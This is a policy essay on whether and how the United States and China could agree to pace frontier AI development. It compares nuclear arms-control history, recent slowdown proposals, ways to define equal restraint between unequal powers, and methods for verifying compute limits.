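Chinese officials say that a weaker country should not have to freeze its inferiority. This argument explains China's refusal of nuclear talks well, and the phrase "at this stage" leaves room for a different answer once its arsenal is larger. The argument also fits the Lima statement, which did not limit the size of anyone's forces. It explains the anti-satellite case less well. The United States had more advanced missile interceptors, but China had already shown that it could destroy a satellite, and the ban would have applied equally to both.

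Distrust of transparency is another possible reason. A numerical limit requires declarations and inspections, and a small arsenal is easier to destroy if the enemy knows where it is. Some in China also believe that secrecy makes the arsenal look more formidable, according to *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman 2025). Lima required no openness, so it fits this explanation too. But outsiders could have checked the anti-satellite ban without entering China, and Beijing still refused it. China has also had an agreement with Russia since 2009 to give notice of ballistic missile launches. It has no such agreement with the United States, which suggests that it objects to some observers more than others.

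In other cases Beijing seems to have used its participation as leverage. It suspended the nuclear talks to protest arms sales to Taiwan, and if Trump's account is right, it has said it would stop its buildup only if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. The anti-satellite refusal also fits, because joining would have weakened China's campaign for its own treaty. A government can sincerely want limits and still seek concessions for agreeing to them.

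The least hopeful explanation is that China isn't interested in restraint. It has nearly doubled its arsenal in six years while calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and it hasn't named a level at which it would stop. An uninterested government could have signed the Lima statement without giving anything up. China's apparent restraint in anti-satellite testing counts slightly against this explanation, although China may have had no further need for such tests.

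China's refusal of nuclear talks does not show whether it lacks interest in arms control or objects to being frozen in second place, because it would refuse in either case. Washington could test this by proposing a common ceiling with room for China to grow, perhaps 1,000 warheads on each side, reached in stages, and asking Beijing to accept it in principle. If China rejected even a plan that ended in equality, its objection to permanent inferiority would look like an excuse, unless it was objecting to the inspections. Washington could check for that by offering a version that relied at first on satellites for verification. The offer would work only if American officials were willing to carry it out, and Trump has said that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

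### What research on reassurance suggests

Freeman argued in June 2025 that one country, typically the stronger one, must make the first move to reassure the other, and that the other must respond for tensions to fall. She recommended that the United States and China both start with unilateral steps that are politically easy at home and fit what they already want to do. For example, the United States could restate its support for a peaceful settlement between China and Taiwan and make its surveillance flights more predictable, while China might show more willingness to use military hotlines.

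Most of her easier steps need little more than a statement from a leader. They could make a crisis less likely, which is her main aim. But they are weak tests of intentions, like small stakes in Kydd's model, because an insincere government can easily copy them. One of her more demanding suggestions would be more informative. The United States could verifiably refrain from expanding missile defences in the Indo-Pacific and tell China that this was a gesture of reassurance. Missile defences worry a country with few warheads more than one with thousands, so this step would address a real Chinese fear. Washington would still learn nothing about China's intentions until China reciprocated.

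Freeman also explains why Cold War experience may not apply to the United States and China. They have no equivalent of the rough strategic parity, vivid memory of the Cuban missile crisis and shared fear of Mao's China that Washington and Moscow had. China's leaders may also hesitate to put effort into a deal that Trump could abandon, especially if its failure would embarrass Xi.

She rates talks on guidelines for the military use of AI as politically easy for China, but an agreement on the subject as politically hard for the United States, where years of bipartisan export controls would make a president look soft for agreeing. If she is right, it might be harder for the American government to make an AI offer than for the Chinese government to start talks. Nuclear talks, which she rates as politically hard for both, have made no progress for years.

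### How far the record applies to AI

China would enter an AI agreement behind the United States, as it would a nuclear one, and would probably object to any limit that kept it behind. It has refused such limits on its nuclear weapons for years, even as American presidents and Chinese diplomats have changed. It would probably also refuse an offer to freeze frontier training at current levels, but that refusal would be weak evidence about how seriously Beijing takes the risk of AI.

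The gap in AI is much smaller than the eight-to-one gap in warheads. This makes equal limits easier to design, because a ceiling on training could bind both countries' best companies at once, but it may not make them easier to accept. A country that needs decades to catch up in warheads loses little by pausing for six months, whereas one that expects to overtake its rival in AI next year might lose the chance to take the lead.

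AI also endangers the country that builds it, which warheads mostly do not. Sullivan notes that arms control has dealt chiefly with states threatening each other, while AI adds the danger of a system that pursues aims its makers never intended. If a Chinese company lost control of such a system, China could be among the first victims. Beijing would then have reason to restrain its own laboratories even if it did not trust Washington, so its record on nuclear arms control may understate its willingness to restrain AI. But it could regulate those laboratories without an agreement with the United States.

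Companies also complicate the comparison, because governments own nuclear arsenals while several competing private companies develop frontier AI in the United States. Sullivan thinks this makes diplomacy harder because more people must take part. The student essay in China Focus draws the opposite conclusion, because it counts about two dozen frontier organisations across both countries, few enough for governments to deal with individually. Both may be right, since officials can summon two dozen chief executives more easily than they can check what their companies are training. Sullivan also points out that algorithms can't be counted by physical signatures, as missiles and warheads can.

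China agreed to joint statements at leaders' meetings in Lima and Shenzhen, but refused when Washington publicly invited it to join arrangements of American design. The two statements also committed China to less than Washington's other requests would have, so it is unclear from the record whether China agreed because of their form or because they required little. The record therefore does not establish that an AI offer should be a joint statement negotiated in private. An offer as demanding as a thirty-day wait, negotiated privately and announced by both presidents together, would help to distinguish between these explanations. It would also take time, since officials spent more than a year on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and companies might replace their AI models several times before the two governments agreed on a limit.

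## What the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 commit each side to do

Few American proposals from 2025 and 2026 for slowing AI specify what China would have to do. Many are appeals to Washington, or steps that one company took for its own reasons. This makes it harder to infer Beijing's intentions from its response, because most of the proposals contain no terms for it to accept or refuse.

The table compares the more definite proposals on five points that an offer would have to settle. The proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field); employees of AI companies; Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei; and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

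| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers restraint | What China must do | How others check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The US, China and other members | Governments join | Keep the same limits | Members track AI chips and their use | When developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Employee letter | Nobody yet | Left open | Left open | With tools that do not exist yet | Left open |
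| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing | Evaluators inside the company could | After six weeks or more |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Each new frontier model | Nothing | Evaluators inside the company could | After 14 days for each model |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | American frontier companies | Each much more capable model | Nothing | Evaluators inside each company | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
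| AI Futures Project's plan | American companies first, then both countries | Nothing at first | Agree to an international slowdown | As the deal provides | Americans resume if talks fail and Beijing seems set on racing |

### Proposals for coordination with China

MIRI's draft agreement from November 2025 comes closest to a text Beijing could sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit well below what companies were already using for their best models in 2023. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect, but people could keep using existing models.

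The ceiling would be the same for both countries, but American companies would still have better models and more chips, so even a Chinese government that feared superintelligence might object that the draft would keep it behind. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and Washington has not offered it to anyone, so Beijing's silence about the draft is not evidence of its intentions.

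The leading companies have supported coordination in vaguer terms. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a memo that they wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In another post, OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

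Such an organisation would need a rule for deciding when a slowdown was necessary. Either government could block a slowdown if the rule required both to agree, but neither would be likely to join without that requirement. Until the two governments settled the rule, a Chinese statement supporting the idea would not commit China to anything.

The employees who signed the July letter also limited their request, asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for pacing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that 1,224 employees had signed by the day after its release, including Amodei and Pachocki, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not call for one now. One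 of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that perhaps nobody would ever need to use the tools.

So the letter contains no pledge, conditional or otherwise, but it does suggest an easier first request to make of China. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that companies and countries could pace development together only if they could verify that the others were keeping to the agreement. Washington could invite Chinese engineers to help build and test ways to verify this, on the model of the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988. Dean Ball, another signatory from OpenAI, thought such a mechanism could start with just the United States and China.

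### Amodei's condition for a pause

Amodei discussed a verified mutual slowdown in February 2026 and returned to the subject in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) sets out three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei's summary of the plan covers the last step in one sentence, which mentions the difficulty of verifying compliance but contains no terms that a Chinese official could accept.

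The second step also depends on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead were six months, American companies could slow down by up to six months whatever China did. Any further slowdown would depend on Chinese restraint.

If China slowed down, the American lead would last longer, so American companies could go more slowly too. The rule would therefore reward China for slowing down, but it would also keep China in second place for longer. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and China's commerce ministry called the essay evidence of American "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming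 American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out, which might make it act sooner.

Amodei also writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about these risks. Shultz adds that American companies are plainly not preventing them. If Shultz is right, Amodei may be underestimating Beijing's interest in a deal.

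On December 6, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026). Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

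The United States would lose little by making such an offer, but it would also learn little from the refusal that Amodei expects. If Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincere, and that a sincere government would accept 10% of the time and an insincere one 3%, the overall chance of acceptance is about 5%. A refusal would lower its estimate of sincerity only to 28%, while an acceptance would raise it to 59%. The main reason to try is therefore the small chance of a pause that works.

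Amodei thinks a different kind of global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would adopt security measures and export controls that constrain China, and China would limit its own AI because AI threatens the Communist Party. That would make China a risk-concerned counterpart, though the risk that concerns its leaders might be losing power. China's restraint would not show that its leaders would keep a promise to Washington, because they would not have made one.

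### The steps Anthropic took alone

In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

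Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who depend on a company's voluntary commitment have no such backing. Beijing would have a further reason for doubt, since it would be relying on an American organisation to vouch for an American company. But evaluators could test methods at Anthropic that inspectors from both countries might later use.

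In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. This is a real but shorter and self-imposed version of the thirty-day wait in earlier examples, which a president would impose on the whole industry.

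Amodei would like American law to go further. He suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait is meant to interrupt the process in which each model speeds up work on the next, without stopping research altogether.

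The evidence suggests that none of this was a signal to China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the November steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning his principles for AI legislation. He also hopes that good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a way to influence companies that compete with Anthropic for staff, most of them American, and it has no obvious effect on the Chinese government.

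Amodei's November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, according to the AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as arguing that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. An Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 holds that democracies must lead in AI development.

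As Osgood's rules require, Anthropic announced its steps and carried them out without waiting for anyone. But it invited American companies and lawmakers to follow, so if no Chinese company adopts a 14-day wait, it would be a mistake to count this as a refusal. To use the wait as a test, someone would first have to ask Beijing or a Chinese company to match it.

### How much time the steps cost

The AI Futures Project has estimated how far these steps would delay milestones such as an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and a later AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs. For the pretraining delay, Lifland refers more loosely to "dangerous capabilities". The last column compares each delay with an illustrative American lead of six months.

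| Step | Milestone | Median delay | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 1% to 2% |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | 8% |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 15% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 33% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | 58% to 83% |

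The six-week delay sets Anthropic back so little because its research and development continues, so it can keep finding improvements while pretraining is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. The waiting periods set Anthropic back more because they recur with each new AI model, which is probably also why they delay the later milestone by more than the earlier one.

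All these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The forecasters assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could use small upgrades immediately would lose less time.

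A delay to a milestone can also reduce a country's lead by less than the length of the delay. *America First*, an essay in the MTS newsletter, argues that if Chinese companies depend on American models for much of their progress, a slowdown in the United States alone might slow both countries. It accepts that this is speculative, and describes Chinese models as lagging the frontier "by only months". Suppose American progress stops for two months and China, with fewer new models to learn from, advances at two thirds of its usual speed. The American lead would shrink by about forty days, compared with two months if China didn't depend on American models.

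If the lead were only three months, a 14-day wait would still leave most of it intact, but a 60- to 90-day wait could use it up before AI automated most white-collar work. Lawmakers who wanted the longer wait would need a way to shorten it if China caught up.

Anthropic's steps would cause so little delay that the United States could take them without much fear of China. For the same reason, an insincere government could easily copy them. Suppose Beijing could obtain a six-month American slowdown by matching one of these steps, and planned to keep working in secret. If we assume that each step would delay a Chinese company as much as an American one, then by the earlier formula, deterring this plan would take an almost 99% chance of detection for a step that causes a delay of two or three days, about 92% for two weeks, and 67% for two months.

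Anthropic's restraint gives Beijing equally weak evidence about American intentions, since a company determined to reach superintelligence first could also accept a three-day delay. A delay may hurt a company's sales more than its technical progress, since customers notice when a new model is late. But Chinese officials who worry about falling further behind care about the technical progress.

Small steps can still help work out the details of larger ones. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly because it lets Anthropic practise this method of pacing. A company that has tried it will know which uses of a new model count as capabilities research, and evaluators will know what records they need to see. Negotiators would have to settle both points before asking China for a matching wait.

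### Pausing first to show China that America is serious

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to take a much larger first step. In Lifland's account, the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He gives MIRI's draft as one of two models for the deal. If the talks fail and the Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China by other means.

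Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and he thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. But even a year or two is longer than a six-month lead, so for the United States to gain that much time without falling behind, Amodei would need China to slow down as well, whether by choice or because of export controls.

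A full pause is a far stronger signal than Anthropic's steps, because the United States would visibly give up time it could not recover. A matching Chinese pause would also be more informative. If China paused all its own research for three months and inspectors could confirm this, it would give up a chance to catch up that an insincere government would badly want.

Beijing could agree to talks without pausing AI development. An insincere government would have good reason to send friendly negotiators and ask for more time, since its laboratories would gain a month on the Americans for each month of talks. A sincere government might also be slow to decide. For the first few months, American officials might be unable to tell the two governments apart, and Beijing would not yet look "determined to race".

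An American pause as long as Gorbachev's test moratorium would last 18 months, three times as long as it would take to use up a six-month lead. But a very short deadline might make a slow government look unwilling, as it would have done with the Bush administration in 1989.

One remedy would be to make China's conduct during the talks part of the test. The United States could pause for thirty days and offer to extend the pause a month at a time, provided that China also paused and admitted inspectors to its largest data centres. If China did not do both within the first month, that would not prove that Beijing was set on racing, but American companies would resume work having lost about a month, plus the time needed to restart. This would weaken the plan as a signal, because a pause that lapses so soon looks less like a change in American intentions.

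### Objections at home

Many of the objections to slowing down have little to do with China. Some people who support pacing worry that a slowdown would never end. A signatory of the employee letter from OpenAI, who uses the name viemccoy, promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and warned against endless bureaucratic conditions for resuming work. This fear has some basis in Amodei's proposed law, under which an agency could extend the waiting period well beyond 90 days. Congress could require a new vote for any wait longer than, say, six months.

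Economic pressure also makes a permanent slowdown less likely. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the stock market was tied to the AI narrative, and that a record third of American wealth was in those stocks. Investors would push hard against a slowdown and, if one began, for AI companies to resume work. Beijing might reasonably doubt that a president would resist them for long.

Companies worry more about rivals at home. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab would only "change who the front-runner is". If Anthropic delays each new model by two weeks and OpenAI does not, OpenAI gains up to two weeks every time. The United States as a whole might lose almost nothing, because another American company would take the lead. But Chinese officials would then see no American slowdown to match.

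An agreement among the companies would solve this, but competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A law that applied to every frontier company would solve both problems. The evidence that other companies would follow without such a law is mixed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. Neither statement was binding. Amodei also reports that a White House accord on superintelligence has since advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, though this does not show that Anthropic's example was the cause.

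A third objection is that companies may support a slowdown to protect their market position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf argues that society can't rely on the industry to restrain itself, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. *America First* raises the related concern that hasty regulation could concentrate the market in a few firms.

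Some rules would favor the leading company. A freeze on new training would preserve its lead, and expensive audits would burden small firms most. But the leader would lose the most from a waiting period, because it has the most to gain from using its model immediately. Anthropic's support for a 60- to 90-day wait is therefore harder to explain as self-interest than support for a freeze would be, at least while Anthropic leads.

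Beijing has the same reason as Karpf to examine who benefits. If Chinese officials think that American companies are slowing down to protect their profits or to keep Chinese competitors behind, they will not take the slowdown as evidence that Americans fear AI. Washington could make that explanation less plausible by proposing limits that burden the leading American companies more than their Chinese competitors, but it would need the companies' cooperation or a law to compel them.

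## Defining and checking equal restraint between unequal powers

Any American offer of mutual restraint has to define what would count as an equal response from China. This is hard because the two countries start from different positions, and researchers disagree about how far apart they are.

### How large the gap is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data page from the independent research group Epoch AI. China therefore has about 14% as much compute as the United States.

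Estimates of China's share of AI computing power depend on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database but measures gigawatts of power, and puts China's share at around 11%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. If so, an agreement that gave both countries equal gigawatts would leave China with less computing power.

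The two countries' models are much closer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, with models that companies keep private. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin) similarly put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14.

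The choice of test explains much of this spread. CAISI (2026), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. On the benchmarks its developer chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished software engineering test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models were 8 to 10 months behind, than on public ones, where they were 4 to 6 months behind. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can tune their models to public ones. But Beijing may not accept a measure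 that depends on secret tests run by the American government.

The gap also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for hacking than Raschka does for general ability. The gap changes over time too. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and by December 3 the lag had grown by another 29 days because no better open model had replaced it.

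All these estimates compare released models. If an American company keeps its best model private for three months while its Chinese rival releases immediately, a measured gap of three months is really a gap of six.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford's figures gave the best American model a lead of 2.7% in March, as Hajdari reported, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Neither figure measures how long China would need to close the gap.

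Under Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, American companies could slow down by three months if Raschka's figure for the lead is right, or by eight if CAISI's is. Chinese negotiators could also choose between measures, citing model scores to argue that China is an equal and chip counts to argue that it needs room to grow.

### Four ways to match

Suppose America has 100 units of compute and China has 15, and that without an agreement both would double their compute in a year. These numbers are invented, though the ratio is close to Epoch AI's. The table shows how much compute each country would have after that year under four different rules, and how much each would have given up compared with having no agreement.

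| Rule | America has | China has | America gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 200 | 30 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 15 | 100 units | 15 units |
| Common ceiling of 40 units | 40 | 30 | 160 units | Nothing |
| Cut of 20% from present levels | 80 | 12 | 120 units | 18 units |
| 60-day wait before using a new model for research | 200 | 30 | 60 days of research use per model | 60 days of research use per model |

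An American negotiator could call the freeze more than fair, because America gives up nearly seven times as many units as China, and each country gives up half of what it would have had. A Chinese negotiator would reply that America still has nearly seven times as much compute and that the agreement forbids China from catching up. Beijing objects to nuclear limits for the same reason.

Under a common ceiling, America would be the one to complain. American companies would have to switch off 60 units they had already bought, while China could keep building as planned for the first year. China could call this equal because both countries would face the same limit, but at first only America would give anything up.

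A ceiling on single training runs, unlike a ceiling on a country's total, doesn't limit how many runs a country can do at once. If no run could use more than ten units, both countries could reach the limit, but America could do ten such runs at once and China only one. MIRI's draft agreement has a ceiling of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who present the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, admit that it would cede America's technological lead. Since China could object to America's larger stock of chips, both sides could call the same ceiling unfair.

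Equal percentage cuts can favor the stronger side, even though they look neutral because they preserve the ratio. If training a frontier model took 13 units, America could still train six at once after a 20% cut, while China could no longer train any.

The waiting period doesn't require either side to give up chips and, if both comply, should keep the lead in months roughly the same, though the leader would lose more research. But the rule needs to define a new frontier model. If the term means a model better than any other in the world, Chinese companies might never have to wait, since every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's measure. Both countries would have to wait if each new model were instead compared with the country's own previous best.

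### Agreed inequality and a slower way to parity

How much a freeze would hurt China depends on what would happen without one. Epoch AI found that China's share of compute had fallen over time, and its researchers expect Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If America would otherwise triple its compute while China doubled its own, a freeze would keep America's lead from growing to ten to one. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031. A Chinese government that believed this forecast would expect to lose from a freeze.

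Japan faced a similar choice in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. Japanese negotiators had wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%, partly because the United States could have built a much larger lead in an unrestricted arms race, and partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to most of their islands in the western Pacific.

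Even so, many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and their faction gained influence. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. They had lasted more than a decade, so a weaker power may accept inequality for some time if it gets something else in return. But Japan's signature in 1922 was a very poor guide to its intentions in the 1930s.

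A rule that narrowed the gap over time might cause less resentment. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, without saying how to divide the allowance. If America started with 100 units of compute and China with 15, and each could add ten a year, they would have 150 and 65 after five years. The ratio would fall from nearly seven to one to a little over two to one, without either country having to switch off any chips.

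American critics would rightly say that such an agreement would help a rival catch up. But China might be unable to use its allowance, because its access to chips depends partly on American export controls.

### Progress that a limit on chips would miss

Once a company has published a model's weights, the model can't be recalled under any agreement. Others can improve it with much less compute than the original training took. Graylin says that Cursor, an American company, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Companies in both countries could keep doing this during a freeze on large training runs, and the two governments might argue over which country had made the progress.

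Distillation would mostly help China, because American models are stronger. If an agreement froze frontier training but allowed small training runs, Chinese companies could keep narrowing the gap by training their models on American models' outputs. A waiting period could have the same effect if, for example, it barred an American company from using a new model in its own research for the first sixty days of sales, while Chinese companies learned from it immediately.

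Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, noting that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that most laboratories distil their own and each other's models. If Graylin is right, a ban on distillation would do less to protect the American lead than Washington might hope.

Better algorithms weaken any limit on compute. If efficiency doubled in a year, the frozen 100 and 15 units would do the work of 200 and 30, which is what the two countries would have had without a freeze if algorithms had not improved. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms. This makes their agreement harder to check, because developing a new algorithm takes far less equipment than a frontier training run.

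Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count as each country's. Chinese companies can generally rent American chips abroad without breaking export rules. If they rented five units this way in the worked example, China would have 15 units counted by location and 20 counted by use. American companies also own data centres abroad, so each government would favor the definition that counted more of the other's chips.

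Smuggled chips could give even a sincere government a reason to hide compute from inspectors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Beijing might fear that if it declared these chips, which entered China in breach of American law, Washington would punish the companies using them. If it hid the chips and inspectors found them, the inspectors would conclude that it was cheating. An amnesty for declared chips would remove this reason to hide them.

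### Counting chips and watching data centres

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start with factory and sales records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests comparing these records with the chips each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. To cover chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would add intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

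Records of new chips would do little to help find those that have already disappeared. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect. The gap is about 16 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Some of these chips may be in data centres that analysts already watch, but an estimate this uncertain could not show that China had no secret project.

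The stricter the limit, the fewer hidden chips it takes to break it. At half its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. They would need about 16 years to match the training of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To match it in two months, a secret project would need about 100,000 chips, more than Horinger has.

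So inspectors could enforce a ceiling near the frontier by watching large sites, but to enforce one as low as MIRI's, they would also have to find small clusters. This is probably why Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach MIRI's ceiling.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the data centre holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts for computing. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about available chips. Continuations compares data centres to the nuclear sites that states declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and suggests that data centres would be easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because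 they are visible from space and give off heat.

Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, however. A data centre running a model for customers may look the same from above as one training a new model. A government could also spread secret work across several smaller sites or replace old chips with better ones in an existing building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs something like a "know your customer" scheme, under which sellers identify their buyers, to learn how China uses its compute.

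Equipment inside a data centre could reveal more. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm built. The pilot combines devices that record network traffic with recomputation, in which a checker repeats some of the work and compares the results. Such equipment might confirm that a set of chips was only running existing models, or that a training run was using the agreed code and data, without revealing the model itself. But the pilot covers only one rack of chips, and such equipment can't monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

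### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja propose sending human inspectors into each country's leading AI companies. The inspectors would see staff communications, code, work logs and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could also question employees and have AI systems search the records for suspicious activity. According to Choussat and Khoja, companies already keep much of this information, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes.

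Of these rules, a waiting period would restrict each side's chips the least but require the most intrusive inspections. Satellites and sales records can help to check a freeze on total compute, but they can't show whether a company used its newest model to design the next one.

Inspectors would still miss a project in an undeclared laboratory. They could also miss managers' spoken instructions in a declared laboratory, or research presented there as routine product work.

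Inspections would also burden the leading country more, because inspectors who read a company's code can learn how to copy its methods, and the leading country has more to lose from this. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would change little because foreign spies can already steal these secrets. Inspections would probably still make copying easier, since stealing a secret takes effort and may fail, while an inspector would have permission to read the code. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build a better one.

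### Do the methods already exist?

Choussat and Khoja think existing methods are good enough to start a slowdown and that only political will is missing. They also report that skeptics expect governments to reject checks that expose trade secrets, and think the devices that might protect those secrets are not yet robust against a determined state. For example, the Chinese government might fake a chip's workload or physically extract the keys that secure a monitoring device.

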